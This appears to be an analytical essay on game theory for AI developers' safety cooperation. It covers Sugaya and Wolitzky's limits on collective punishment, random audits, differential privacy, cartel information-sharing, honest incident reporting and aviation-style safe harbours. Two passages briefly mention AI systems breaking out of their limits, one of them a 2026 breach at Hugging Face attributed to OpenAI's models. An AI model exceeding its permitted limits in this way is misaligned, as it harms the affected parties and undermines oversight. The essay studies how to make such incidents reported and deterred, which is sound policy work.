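Collective punishment works again if players are extremely patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that such players can use a test that fails only if every player has a bad outcome. Ten developers using this test would keep 96% of the surplus, but they would have to expect the game to last more than 100 million years.

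The theorem holds even if everyone sees each player's outcome by name, because a group that can only reward everyone or punish everyone needs just one yes-or-no signal to decide which to do. A regulator that published each developer's record would therefore not help a large group whose only response was to abandon care together. The group would have to use the names to sanction specific developers.

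### How much information a total can carry

Sugaya and Wolitzky's first theorem limits what a large group can achieve with any agreement based on the same total, including agreements that treat players differently. The theorem uses channel capacity, a measure from information theory.

The mutual information between a signal and the players' outcomes is how much seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about those outcomes, on average. The channel capacity, C, is the highest value this can take, whatever the players do. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals. An on/off alarm therefore carries at most one bit, and a report limited to "none", "a few" or "many" carries at most 1.6 bits, however many developers it covers.

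The capacity of an exact total grows very slowly with the size of the group. For ten developers, the total has eleven possible values and carries at most 3.5 bits, or about a third of a bit per developer. For 1,000 developers, it carries at most 10 bits, or about a hundredth of a bit per developer. A list of every developer's outcome could carry one bit per developer in a group of any size. The same is true of other systems that monitor members separately, such as the eBay and Airbnb ratings that Sugaya and Wolitzky give as examples.

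The theorem requires independent lapses. Whatever a player does, each of its possible outcomes must have at least some minimum probability m, which is 0.1 in the developers' game. In any Nash equilibrium, the players' average gain from deviating is then at most

√( δ/(1 − δ) × C/n ) × κ × (range of payoffs), where κ = √2 × (1 − 2m)/m.

C is measured using natural logarithms, so one bit is about 0.69. When C/n is far below 1 − δ, the limit is close to zero and average play is nearly static.

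Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof starts from the square-root limit on average gains, which depends on how easily the group can detect a deviation, and adds two steps. First, a player affects the signal only through its own outcome, so if its conduct strongly affects the signal, the signal must contain a lot of information about that outcome. Second, if outcomes are independent, the signal's information about each player adds up to no more than its total information. The average player's share is therefore at most C/n.

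An announcement can also reveal more about the developers together than the sum of what it reveals about each one. Suppose two developers each independently have a bad outcome with probability one half, and a regulator announces only whether the number of bad outcomes is odd or even. The announcement gives one bit of information about the pair but none about either developer alone.

Earlier theorems by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, and by Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, measured information by the number of possible signals. Channel capacity is at least as strict a measure, and often stricter, because a signal can have many possible values and still be mostly noise. For example, a price or an estimated share with a fixed amount of random error can take infinitely many values, but its capacity stays bounded as the group grows.

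The new theorem also depends less on impatience. Arguments like the earlier ones rule out cooperation when n is large relative to log(number of signals)/(1 − δ)², whereas the new theorem does so when n is large relative to C/(1 − δ). If 1 − δ falls to a tenth of its value, the group must be 100 times as large for the earlier approach to rule out cooperation, but only ten times as large for the new one, for a given C.

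For a particular group the limit can be very loose. With m = 0.1, κ is about 11. At δ = 0.9, the formula then rules out universal care only for groups above roughly 13,000 developers if they see just an on/off alarm, and above roughly 230,000 if they see an exact total, so it places no limit on a group of ten. The formula is mainly useful for showing how the information a group needs grows with its size. For a fixed δ, the number of bits per period must rise in proportion to the number of players, but the information in a total grows more slowly than that.

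The limit also applies to the average player, so a few players may still have a lot to gain from deviating. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a market where one seller is tempted to supply low-quality goods and many buyers have no reason to deviate. A signal about the seller alone is enough to support good conduct, however many buyers there are. If only three of 100 AI companies were tempted to rush, a total covering just those three could likewise support cooperation.

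### What a yearly total could support today

Only a few companies develop frontier AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve with published frontier safety policies, out of twenty that signed the 2024 Seoul AI summit commitments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) also assesses twelve companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

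At these sizes, exact totals can support a good deal of cooperation. The next table keeps δ at 0.9 per quarter and the lapse rates at 10% and 90%. The yearly total counts bad outcomes over four quarters, and the calculation includes the delay before anyone can respond.

| Number of developers | Surplus kept with quarterly totals | Surplus kept with a yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 96% |
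| 12 | 83% | 85% |
| 20 | 61% | 67% |

Twelve developers do slightly better than ten did earlier only because the cut-off has to be a whole number. Publishing once a year does not make them worse off here, since four quarters of evidence make up for the delay. But the punishments have to be long, with all twelve rushing for about six years after any year with eight or more bad outcomes. Even if nobody broke the agreement, a punishment would begin after an average of ten years of care.

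A yearly total would work less well if developers' lapses had common causes. AI companies use similar methods, so one flaw may affect several of them in the same quarter. Suppose a shared flaw causes bad outcomes at three or more of ten developers in 10% of quarters, however careful the developers are. With quarterly totals and a cut-off of three, false alarms rise from 7% to 16% of quarters, and the surplus kept falls from 82% to 54%.

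Sugaya and Wolitzky extend their capacity theorem to lapses that may be related within groups of k players but are independent across groups, replacing C in the formula with k × C. If all the players' lapses can be related, the limit no longer tightens as the number of players grows, which weakens the theorem but does not make cooperation easier.

A total of very rare events, such as California's "critical safety incidents", would support almost no cooperation. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of such an incident in a year and one that rushes has a 1% chance. If one of twelve careful developers rushes for a year, the chance of a total above zero rises from 1.2% to 2.1%. The harshest possible response, permanent rushing by everyone, would reduce the present value of that developer's payoffs by about 0.76, measured in units of one year's payoff. The added risk of that response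 therefore lowers its expected payoff by only about 0.007, while rushing gains it 0.15. To deter rushing, the total would have to include much more common events, such as near misses or unfinished tests.

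## Can audits, a confidential regulator or private messages restore cooperation?

Instead of publishing a total, an auditor could examine a few developers at random each quarter and publish the findings under their names. Suppose each of the ten developers has a 10% chance of an audit in any quarter, independently of the others, and must choose between care and rushing before it knows. The auditor always recognises rushing and never accuses a careful developer. (The calculations for the developers' game, here and below, are illustrative and come from no published source.)

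If all ten agree to rush for ever after the first exposure, a developer that rushes gains 0.14 at once and runs a 10% risk of losing 0.4 in every later quarter. The threat deters it if

0.1 × 0.4 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.14,

which holds for any δ of about 0.78 or more. When everybody saw everything, a δ of 0.26 was enough. The audits demand more patience, but they never expose a careful developer, so the agreement never breaks down by accident and the developers keep the whole surplus. The size of the group hardly matters. In a very large group the gain from rushing approaches 0.2, and the required δ rises only to 0.83.

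More patient developers need fewer audits. At δ = 0.9, a 3.9% chance of an audit each quarter is enough. That works out to about one audit per developer every six and a half years, or roughly three audits every two years across all ten.

### Why rare proof works better than constant suspicion

These audits are (0, 0.1)-differentially private. One developer's choice affects the published findings only if the auditor picks that developer, so that choice can change the probability of any result by at most 0.1. Pai and colleagues note that when ε is zero, the definition of differential privacy reduces to the total variation measure that Green and Sabourian used in their earlier theorems.

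A noised count with ε = 0.2 and γ = 0 looks about equally private by that measure, because the most it can change the probability of any result is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), also about 0.1. But at ε = 0.2, no symmetric agreement based on the count can sustain any care, however patient the developers are.

The two signals differ in how often innocent developers are punished. Under pure ε-privacy, any result that can follow a breach must also appear when nobody has broken the agreement, at least e^(−ε) times as often. At ε = 0.2, that is at least 82% as often. The group therefore punishes the innocent nearly as often as the guilty, and harsher punishments make each mistake more damaging. A positive γ allows a result that has a probability of 0.1 after a breach and zero otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, so the group can threaten the harshest punishment available without ever imposing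 it on an innocent developer.

The collapse result does not reflect this difference, because it adds ε and γ. For these audits, it rules out universal care only when δ is below about 0.58. Permanent universal care is actually impossible for δ up to 0.78, because the others can take at most 0.4 per quarter from a developer, while the result allows for a loss of 1. The square-root limit does not apply to audits that can produce conclusive evidence.

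These audits would not work with the tiny γ that designers of private statistics usually choose. If γ were one in a million, the ten developers would need to expect their game to last more than 85,000 years for the same threat to sustain cooperation. An auditor has to leak on purpose, and fairly often. If each quarterly choice has a 10% chance of being leaked, there is a 34% chance that at least one of a developer's four choices in a year becomes public. Publishing only the breaches would keep careful developers from ever being named, but γ would still be 0.1 because the privacy definition protects developers that rush as well as those that take care.

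### When a careful developer can fail an audit

Auditors make mistakes, and careful developers sometimes have bad outcomes by chance. Suppose, as before, that a careful developer has a bad outcome in 10% of quarters and a rushing one in 90%, and that the auditor sees only the outcome. A careful developer then receives an adverse finding in 1% of quarters and a rushing developer in 9%.

An adverse finding is fairly strong evidence that the named developer rushed, with a likelihood ratio of nine. But if all ten developers rush after any adverse finding, each is exposed to the others' bad luck. At least one finding appears in 9.6% of quarters when everyone is careful and in 16.9% when one developer rushes, a ratio of only 1.8.

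Now suppose the developer with the adverse finding pays a penalty and everybody else carries on as before. With ten developers, the penalty must be worth at least 0.14/0.08 = 1.75, or nearly three quarters' earnings under full cooperation. A careful developer loses 0.0175 per quarter on average to undeserved penalties. That cost barely changes as the group grows:

| Number of developers | Average audits per quarter | Surplus kept if everyone is punished after any adverse finding | Surplus kept if only the named developer pays |
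|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 54% | 96% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 19% | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | None | 94% |
| 1,000 | 100 | None | 94% |

The figures for collective punishment assume that the developers are patient enough for it to deter them, which requires a δ of about 0.9 when there are ten developers. The figures for the penalty assume that the money leaves the group. If the other developers receive it, the group loses nothing.

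Developers have no such penalty inside the game, where they can punish only by rushing, which hurts everyone else too. A public-goods example by Sugaya and Wolitzky suggests a gentler method, in which favoured players contribute less often than disfavoured ones. The ten developers could agree that each may skip the safety work one quarter in ten, and that a developer with an adverse finding loses its exemptions. Each lost exemption would lower that developer's payoff by 0.14 and raise each of the others' by 0.06. The threat is weak, because even losing the exemptions for ever would deter only a developer with a δ above 0.99. Deterring less patient developers requires a sanction from outside the game.

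### How many audits does a larger group need?

In their 2026 paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a positive theorem to set beside their limits on cooperation. It covers groups in which the public sees a separate, independent signal about each player, and random auditing is their leading case. Let a be the chance that an auditor reveals a given player's outcome in a period. If

(1 − δ) × log(n) / a

is close enough to zero, the players can sustain almost any payoffs that are better for all of them than a static equilibrium.

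If players discount the future only because the game may end, a/(1 − δ) is the expected number of audits each player faces before the game ends. That number must be large compared with the logarithm of the group's size. Going from ten developers to 1,000 triples the logarithm, so each developer needs about three times as many audits, and the auditor must carry out about 300 times as many in total. The theorem describes how the number of audits must grow with the group's size, but it doesn't give the minimum number needed for a group of ten.

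The channel capacity of random audits grows in proportion to the group, as Sugaya and Wolitzky's negative theorem requires for cooperation, while that of an anonymous total does not. The two theorems therefore agree except for the factor of log(n), so no other form of monitoring could do much better than random audits with the same amount of information.

The logarithm comes from the way the proof handles rewards and penalties. The players divide time into long blocks, and in each block every player builds up a balance of rewards and penalties from its own signals. At the end of the block, the group settles each balance by adjusting what that player can expect in the next one. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so most balances stay small enough to settle. Occasionally one grows too large for the group to keep motivating that player, and everyone's behaviour changes until the block ends.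 The chance of this for any one player falls exponentially as a/(1 − δ) rises, but a group of n players faces that risk n times. Because each balance depends only on the player's own signals, nobody can gain by making another player's balance too large.

Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that in large groups, sanctions aimed at individuals work far better than collective ones, even when information is too scarce to monitor everyone closely. They present this as a new prediction, testable with experiments or field data.

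### A regulator who sees the names

Developers may refuse to let an auditor publish findings that name them, but they might accept a regulator that sees named reports and publishes only a total.

The square-root limit covers such cases because Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) prove it for what they call the blind game. In this game, only a neutral mediator observes the signals. At the start of each period, the mediator privately sends each player a recommendation, which the player is free to ignore. The players see nothing else.

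Players in the blind game can sustain any outcome that they can sustain in the original game. The mediator works out what each player would have done after seeing its signals in the original game and recommends that action. A player who wanted to follow the plan in the original game still wants to follow it, because it now has less information with which to plan a profitable breach. Any limit on cooperation in the blind game therefore applies to the original game too.

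Suppose δ is 0.9 and the public total has an ε of 0.1. If the total is all that anyone learns, no equilibrium contains any care. If a regulator also sees every developer's outcome by name, with lapse rates of 10% and 90%, the chi-squared divergence rises from 0.01 to about 7.1, and the same formula puts the ceiling on care at 99.8% of cases. Hiding the names from rivals does not lower that ceiling. A mediator that receives only the noised total cannot raise the ceiling above zero, whatever it advises the developers.

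A ceiling does not guarantee that cooperation is possible. Aoyagi (2005) shows that patient players can sustain better payoffs than in a static equilibrium when a mediator collects their private information and issues non-binding instructions. This result requires that the other players together monitor each player almost perfectly.

Both results depend on what the mediator learns. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a tighter version of their limit for a mediator who relies on players' own reports. In this version, a player who breaks the agreement also tells whichever lie helps it most. If a developer's own report is the only evidence about it, and the developer can file the same report whether or not it rushed, the mediator learns nothing about its conduct.

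### What could the regulator do to a developer?

The mediator in the blind game can only give advice. If it discovers that one developer rushed, it can advise the other nine to rush, but this is again a wasteful collective punishment. A regulator needs its own sanctions to punish only the developer that rushed.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement or departing from its own published safety framework. The last violation matters most here because it means the law penalises conduct as well as poor disclosure. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so the Office of Emergency Services cannot impose one itself.

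A penalty deters a breach if it exceeds the gain from the breach divided by the increase in the probability of having to pay. If a breach raises that probability by 10 percentage points, a $1 million penalty deters only gains of up to $100,000. A company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day. Revenue is not profit, but a company that could release a major model even a few days early might reasonably disregard the fine. The lawsuit might worry it more, since a suit would publicly link it to the breach.

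If rushing carried an expected fine of more than 0.14, care would be each developer's best choice in a single quarter, and universal care would be the static equilibrium. The collapse result would then do no harm, because it would only keep play close to care. But a regulator would be enforcing the agreement instead of the developers, so care would depend on whether the regulator had the evidence and the will to act.

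### Joint differential privacy

A regulator can penalise one developer and still promise that its rivals will learn almost nothing about it. Joint differential privacy is such a promise. When developer A's data change, the joint distribution of the mediator's messages to all the other players may change only slightly, within the usual ε and γ. The mediator's message to A may depend on A's data without limit.

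This is weaker than the condition behind the collapse result, which Pai and colleagues apply to all the players' signals, including A's own. A confidential penalty notice violates the stricter condition because it depends heavily on what A did, but it fully satisfies the weaker, joint condition if nobody else can tell that A received it.

Kearns, Pai, Rogers, Roth and Ullman use the joint definition in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015). In their model, players tell a mediator private facts about themselves, and the mediator suggests an action to each. For example, a navigation service asks drivers for their destinations and proposes routes. One driver's report hardly affects the other drivers' routes, so lying does little to reduce traffic on the driver's own route. The suggested route is also close to the best one given where everyone else is going, so the driver has little reason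 to ignore it.

They prove that in large games a mediator of this kind can lead players to an approximate equilibrium of the game they would play if they all knew each other's private facts. In general, the mediator must be able to verify the private facts of players who choose to take part, but this is unnecessary in congestion games, such as drivers choosing routes.

Such a mediator can therefore help players find a good equilibrium of the stage game only when one exists. In the developers' game the only static equilibrium is for everyone to rush, so honest advice to each developer would be to rush. Pai and colleagues describe mechanisms in this line of work as having "extremely weak powers of enforcement". The privacy promise prevents stronger enforcement through the other players. If the messages to nine developers barely depend on what the tenth did, their later conduct cannot depend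 on it much either. The regulator has to penalize the tenth directly, in a way that lowers its payoff whatever its rivals do.

### Messages between developers

Developers could also talk to each other without a regulator. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studied players who see private signals and exchange public messages about them. Giving players a reason to reveal what they saw can waste some of the gains from cooperation, but delaying the revelations makes deterring breaches less wasteful. With at least three players, Compte proved a folk theorem based on the threat of a return to static equilibrium. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, also proved a folk theorem with communication.

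Those theorems let players become as patient as necessary. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, hold patience fixed and ask when communication changes what players can achieve. They first derive an upper bound on what players can achieve without communicating, which depends on δ and on how much one player's breach can change the probabilities of the signals that the other players see. They then construct an equilibrium in which every player publicly reports its signal each period. The players combine the reports into a single score, and a low score makes punishment more likely.

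Sending a message does not directly affect anyone's payoff, and nobody can verify what it says, so the players have to compare their messages with each other. This works if their signals agree closely when everybody cooperates and less closely when somebody does not. Awaya and Krishna suggest that this pattern is natural where cooperation means gathering information about the same uncertainty.

Safety testing might work this way. Suppose that in half of all quarters a new flaw affects every developer's models. A developer that runs the agreed tests can tell whether the flaw is present 95% of the time, and one that rushes has to guess. Each quarter, all ten developers simultaneously announce whether they have the flaw. One answer alone is no evidence of rushing, since careful and rushing developers both say yes half the time. But if the other nine are careful, their majority will almost always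 be right, so a careful developer contradicts it in about 5% of quarters and a guesser in 50%. Each contradiction is therefore evidence against a named developer, with a likelihood ratio of about ten. Without the messages, the other nine would learn nothing about a breach.

The scheme would fail if a developer could learn the answer without testing. For instance, a company that had skipped its tests could answer correctly if it had received a warning about the same flaw through the Frontier Model Forum.

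Awaya and Krishna note that when all players see the same public signal and have some shared source of randomness, communication adds nothing to what they can achieve with strategies based on that signal. Developers who know only the published total therefore have nothing useful to tell each other about it. Communication can also be useless when a breach makes the players' signals agree more closely. The limit from differential privacy applies with or without communication, as Awaya and Krishna point out, because messages based on private signals are only a form of post-processing.

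*Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) studies games in which each player sees only its own payoff, which depends on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network. With communication, a full folk theorem holds for every payoff function in the class studied if and only if no two players have the same neighbours. For example, if a company has been harmed and suspects either A or B, another company that deals with A but not with B can identify the culprit by reporting whether it was harmed too. The condition fails in a network where everybody affects everybody. The ten developers share one public reputation, so all the others suffer equally whoever rushes, and comparing their losses would not identify the culprit.

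### When less information helps a cartel

Some cartels could have shared each company's sales figures but chose to share only totals. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes how members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales. They saw only the sum, so each could work out its own market share but nobody else's. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene gave their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. These cartels were plainly illegal, so the secrecy is hard to explain as an attempt to comply with the law.

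Sugaya and Wolitzky identify three effects of giving a cartel's members more information. It makes breaches easier to detect and helps members adapt their prices to the market, but it also helps a member choose when and how to cheat. In their main model, each firm keeps to its home market. The others can see an intrusion anyway, and a firm doesn't need to know about demand abroad to set its prices at home. Better information about foreign markets therefore mainly helps a potential intruder find where it could make the most money, so the cartel needs more patient members to survive.

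The argument that better information can hurt cooperation depends on firms having private information. If all signals are public and firms base their actions only on them, better information cannot hurt, because the firms could always agree to act on a deliberately blurred version of the signals. Such an agreement would not work for private information, because nobody can make a firm ignore what it has learned.

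In the basic developers' game, rushing always gains 0.14, so there is no best moment to cheat. Suppose it instead gains 0.41 in one quarter in four, when a rival is about to release a major model, and 0.05 in the others, so that the average is still 0.14. If developers cannot tell which quarter they are in, audits with a 10% chance still deter rushing at a δ of 0.78. If they know each other's release plans, the audits must deter a gain of 0.41, which requires a δ of 0.91. A clearing house might therefore do more good by reporting whether developers finished their tests last quarter than by circulating details of work in progress.

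*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner) describes a bidding ring that used the same principle. When its members worried about defection, the ring hid the planned winning bid from the designated losers, so a loser that wanted to cheat could not be sure of undercutting it. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), an intermediary sees the state of demand or costs and decides what to tell competing firms. It maximises their profits through upper censorship, disclosing the state when it is below a cut-off and otherwise revealing only that it is above.

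### What competition law permits

The same research explains why competition authorities care what rivals tell each other. Awaya and Krishna note that antitrust laws in many countries prohibit or restrict communication among firms, on the premise that less communication means less collusion. According to *Information exchange in cartels* (2020), firms can legally exchange totals, perhaps through a third party. The reasoning is that collusion is difficult if nobody can identify the firm that cut its price.

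That paper also shows that the reasoning can fail. In a model where firms cut prices secretly and collusion is difficult without any exchange of information, publishing total sales makes nearly perfect collusion possible. The reasoning also fails in small industries. *Information exchange in cartels* reports that Japan's competition authority refused to let companies in the titanium sponge industry exchange even totals, because there were only two companies and each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

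A competition authority could see an agreement among AI developers to finish tests before release as a restriction on competition because it delays products, even though its purpose is safety rather than higher prices. Exchanges that identify developers and cover release dates or unreleased capabilities would carry the most legal risk, and they are also the ones that would help a developer time a breach. Reports that companies must by law send to a regulator avoid much of this risk because the companies do not share them with each other. Simultaneous answers about whether a known type of flaw is present would also reveal little of commercial value, but the developers would still need advice on whether they could lawfully agree to punish wrong answers.

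## Would developers report honestly, and does privacy help?

In the agreements described so far, a developer that rushes cannot keep its bad outcomes out of the count. In practice, companies often write the reports that might incriminate them. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. If a developer rushes and reports nothing, the others see the same figures they would see if it had been careful.

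Differential privacy might discourage false reporting, because a developer has little to gain by falsifying a report that hardly changes the published total.

### Why privacy makes lying nearly pointless

McSherry and Talwar (2007) made this argument in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* about mechanisms, which are rules for turning people's reports into a decision. Suppose a seller asks every buyer what a product is worth to them and sets one price for all. Buyers have a reason to understate its worth, because that might lower the price. If the seller's method is differentially private, one buyer's answer barely changes the probability of any price, so a buyer gains very little by understating.

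*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) gives a limit on how much someone can gain by lying. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the mechanism is differentially private with ε at most 1 and γ = 0, no one can gain more than 2ε by lying. This limit holds whatever outcome the person wants, and it doesn't require paying people to be honest.

If k developers lie together, the limit on what they can gain from lying is about 2kε, which gives little protection in a small industry. At ε = 0.1, the limit for five developers is 1, the full range of payoffs. Privacy would therefore not stop developers from agreeing to make the whole industry look safer than it is.

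The privacy guarantee also covers only the effects of the published result. Adding noise to California's yearly total would not reduce the risk a developer takes by reporting honestly to the Office of Emergency Services, which sees the developer's name on the report.

### The same limit removes the deterrent

In the repeated game, a developer cares about its report because the others react to the published total. Changing one report can raise the present value of the developer's later payoffs by at most η = δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ). This is the same limit that applies to punishments, and it follows from the reasoning behind the collapse result.

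With δ = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0, a lie can gain at most 0.009. But a developer that rushes and admits it also loses at most 0.009, and rushing gains 0.14. The developers would have almost no reason to lie and almost nothing to stop them from rushing. (The calculations for the developers' game, here and below, are illustrative and come from no published source.)

With less noise, the agreement again deters rushing, but developers again have a reason to lie. Under the earlier agreement for ε = 1, all ten developers rush forever once the published count falls below about 7.1. If one developer rushes and admits it, the chance that the count falls below this threshold in any quarter rises from 2.8% to 7.6%. The extra risk lowers that developer's expected payoff by about 0.14, just enough to cancel its gain from rushing. If it falsely reports that it was careful, the risk stays at 2.8% and it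 keeps the whole gain.

A developer thinking of rushing will plan to file whichever report, honest or false, brings it the smaller loss. To deter it, both reports must therefore carry a loss of at least 0.14. Noise reduces the loss from an honest report but does not increase the loss from a false one. Privacy can make developers more willing to admit a breach, but only by reducing the consequences of the breach.

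False reports become costly if somebody, such as an auditor, can check them and penalise the false ones.

### Careless and missing reports

A developer has little reason to prepare a report carefully if the report barely affects the published figure. Suppose thoroughly searching one quarter's logs reduces a developer's payoff by 0.02, and its only reason to search is to make the published figure more accurate. If ε is 0.01 and the figure can affect its payoff by at most 1, a better report can raise its expected payoff by at most about 0.01. The developer will not search, and it may report no incidents in good faith because it has found none.

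Xiao (2011) argues in *Is privacy compatible with truthfulness?* that people need some outside incentive to contribute to a private database, and that the data may otherwise be false. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) point out in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that under McSherry and Talwar's approach every possible report, true or false, is approximately a best choice. A lie can even be slightly better than the truth whatever everyone else does. These small lies can add up, since ten developers who each leave out one incident lower the reported total by ten.

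Nissim and colleagues also note that economists attribute free-riding on public goods to players' lack of influence. Care is a public good in the developers' game.

Their solution is to make each report matter a lot on rare occasions. In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes and asks people to rank all three. It usually picks a pair at random, favouring pairs that suit people better overall, so one person's ranking has little effect. Very occasionally, it picks the pair without using the rankings, then gives each person whichever of the two they ranked higher. In that case, a false ranking can only hurt the person who gave it.

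Random audits of developers' reports would work in a similar way. But Nissim and colleagues designed their method for large groups. Its shortfall from the best possible outcome, which scores at most 1, shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n), where n is the number of participants. For ten participants, that expression is still about 0.48.

Pai and Roth suggest making reports binding. A buyer who overstates a product's worth might then have to buy it for more than it is worth to them. Similarly, a developer that reports finishing its tests could have to produce the results on request.

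### Records that players can alter

When a game repeats, hiding one incident can improve a developer's record in every later period. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies a very large population in which each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with a new, randomly chosen partner each period. Each player carries a record of signals about its past actions and can alter that record before every meeting. The partner sees only the resulting record, not the player's age or what it changed. After each period, a fixed share of players leaves and newcomers replace them.

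Pei proves that sufficiently long-lived players almost never cooperate if they can erase whichever signals they choose but cannot add false ones. The same is true if monitoring is noisy and they can add any number of false signals but cannot erase real ones. Monitoring is noisy when every signal that can follow a breach can also follow cooperation.

If players can erase signals, a player can always defect, delete the new signal and meet its next partner with the same record as before. The value of its record therefore never falls, and the player will cooperate only if cooperating is likely to raise that value noticeably. Since the value has a maximum, the player can have a reason to cooperate in only a limited number of periods, which are a negligible part of a very long life.

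Take a two-player dilemma with the same proportions as the developers' game. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and defecting always gains 0.35. With a time preference of 0.9 per quarter, a player who can erase signals cooperates in at most about 35 quarters, however long it lasts. Pei's formula gives these upper limits:

| Expected lifespan | Highest possible average rate of cooperation |
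|---|---|
| 10 quarters | 82% |
| 20 quarters | 69% |
| 100 quarters | 27% |
| 1,000 quarters | 3% |

The reverse happens when players can add signals to their records. A player can give itself today any record it could have tomorrow, so the value of its record never rises. Only the threat of a fall in value can motivate cooperation, and because signals are noisy, players who cooperate sometimes suffer that fall too. After enough falls, a player's record has no value left to lose, and the threat stops working. Full cooperation can still survive if a breach produces a signal that cooperation never produces.

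Players with very short lives also have no reason to cooperate, because they care too little about the future. Those with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation if they are patient, monitoring is precise and the payoffs meet a further condition. With adding, defecting must be more tempting when the partner defects than when the partner cooperates. With erasing, it must be more tempting when the partner cooperates. Newcomers can then cooperate to earn a first good signal, which makes them "seniors" with whom other newcomers cooperate. If players live too long, there are too few newcomers to reward the seniors.

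In the developers' game, a developer gains 0.14 by rushing, whatever the others do, so neither condition holds. For payoffs like these, Pei proves that players always defect, whatever their lifespan, if they can erase signals or if they can add signals to a noisy record. The proof covers equilibria that survive small private variations in payoffs.

An unreported incident resembles an erased signal, and a flattering test result that a company chooses to publish resembles an added one. The match is poor in other respects, because there are only about a dozen frontier developers, and they know each other by name and compete in the same market. Pei cites earlier work showing that players in small communities can cooperate even without information about each other's histories.

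Erasing is also free and undetectable in the model, but other people may know about a real incident. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The model fits better when an incident stays inside the company and only its own staff can find it.

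Rivals also know roughly how long a developer has been operating. If every developer had to file a report each quarter, even when nothing had happened, a missing report would be obvious. A developer could still lie and report no incidents, but an auditor could check that explicit claim.

### How aviation encourages candour

American aviation encourages people to report their mistakes by waiving some penalties for those who do. Its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began a confidential reporting programme in 1975. According to Flying magazine's *ASRS*, the crash of TWA Flight 514 had shown that the industry had no common way to share information about incidents.

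The FAA decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send NASA a report with a strip that identifies them. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It then deletes everything that could identify the people in the report. The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them in enforcement. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let the system's analysts or managers work for the FAA or airlines.

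If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding, but it will impose no fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years
- the person reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

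NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, without removing the names.

The system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, and the FAA's 2021 rules state that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, but researchers, the FAA and accident investigators use it widely. This record is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes on these terms, but much weaker evidence that the system prevents accidents. A rise in voluntary reports could mean either more mistakes or more candour.

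A separate scheme for companies is a closer parallel to reporting by AI developers. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), an airline or repair station reports an apparent violation to the regulator under its own name. The FAA takes no action if the company reports within 24 hours of detecting the violation and before the FAA learns of it from another source, stops the conduct immediately, and agrees to a full fix followed by a self-audit. The violation must not be reckless or intentional, and it must not raise reasonable doubt about whether the company is qualified to operate. Federal rules protect these records from public release.

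### Safe harbours for AI developers

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends testing similar protections, known as safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports from AI developers. ASRS relies on voluntary reports of near misses, whereas GovAI would require AI developers to report them. A legal duty would cover developers that prefer to stay silent, but regulators would struggle to enforce it for incidents that only the developer can see.

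Two of GovAI's other proposals would make those incidents harder to hide. One would require developers to preserve specified data, and the other would make it easier to trace an AI agent to its source. Companies harmed by an agent could then identify the developer responsible, and investigators could check the developer's account against its logs.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers' voluntary investigations of some of the 2026 incidents produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. GovAI would require developers to plan fixes, with follow-up to make sure they carry them out and share the lessons across the industry.

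Others have proposed parts of the same system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent investigation agency. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a safe harbour from legal liability. It also proposes that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a bond upfront and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. In the developers' game, if audits exposed a false report 10% of the time, the threat of losing a bond worth 1.4, more than two quarters' earnings under full cooperation, would deter rushing.

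By contrast, SAFE, a proposed system backed by more than 120 organisations for reporting AI-agent incidents, had no safe harbour or independent recipient for reports in August 2026, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026). Its draft names nine kinds of evidence to preserve, but reports would go to the alliance itself.

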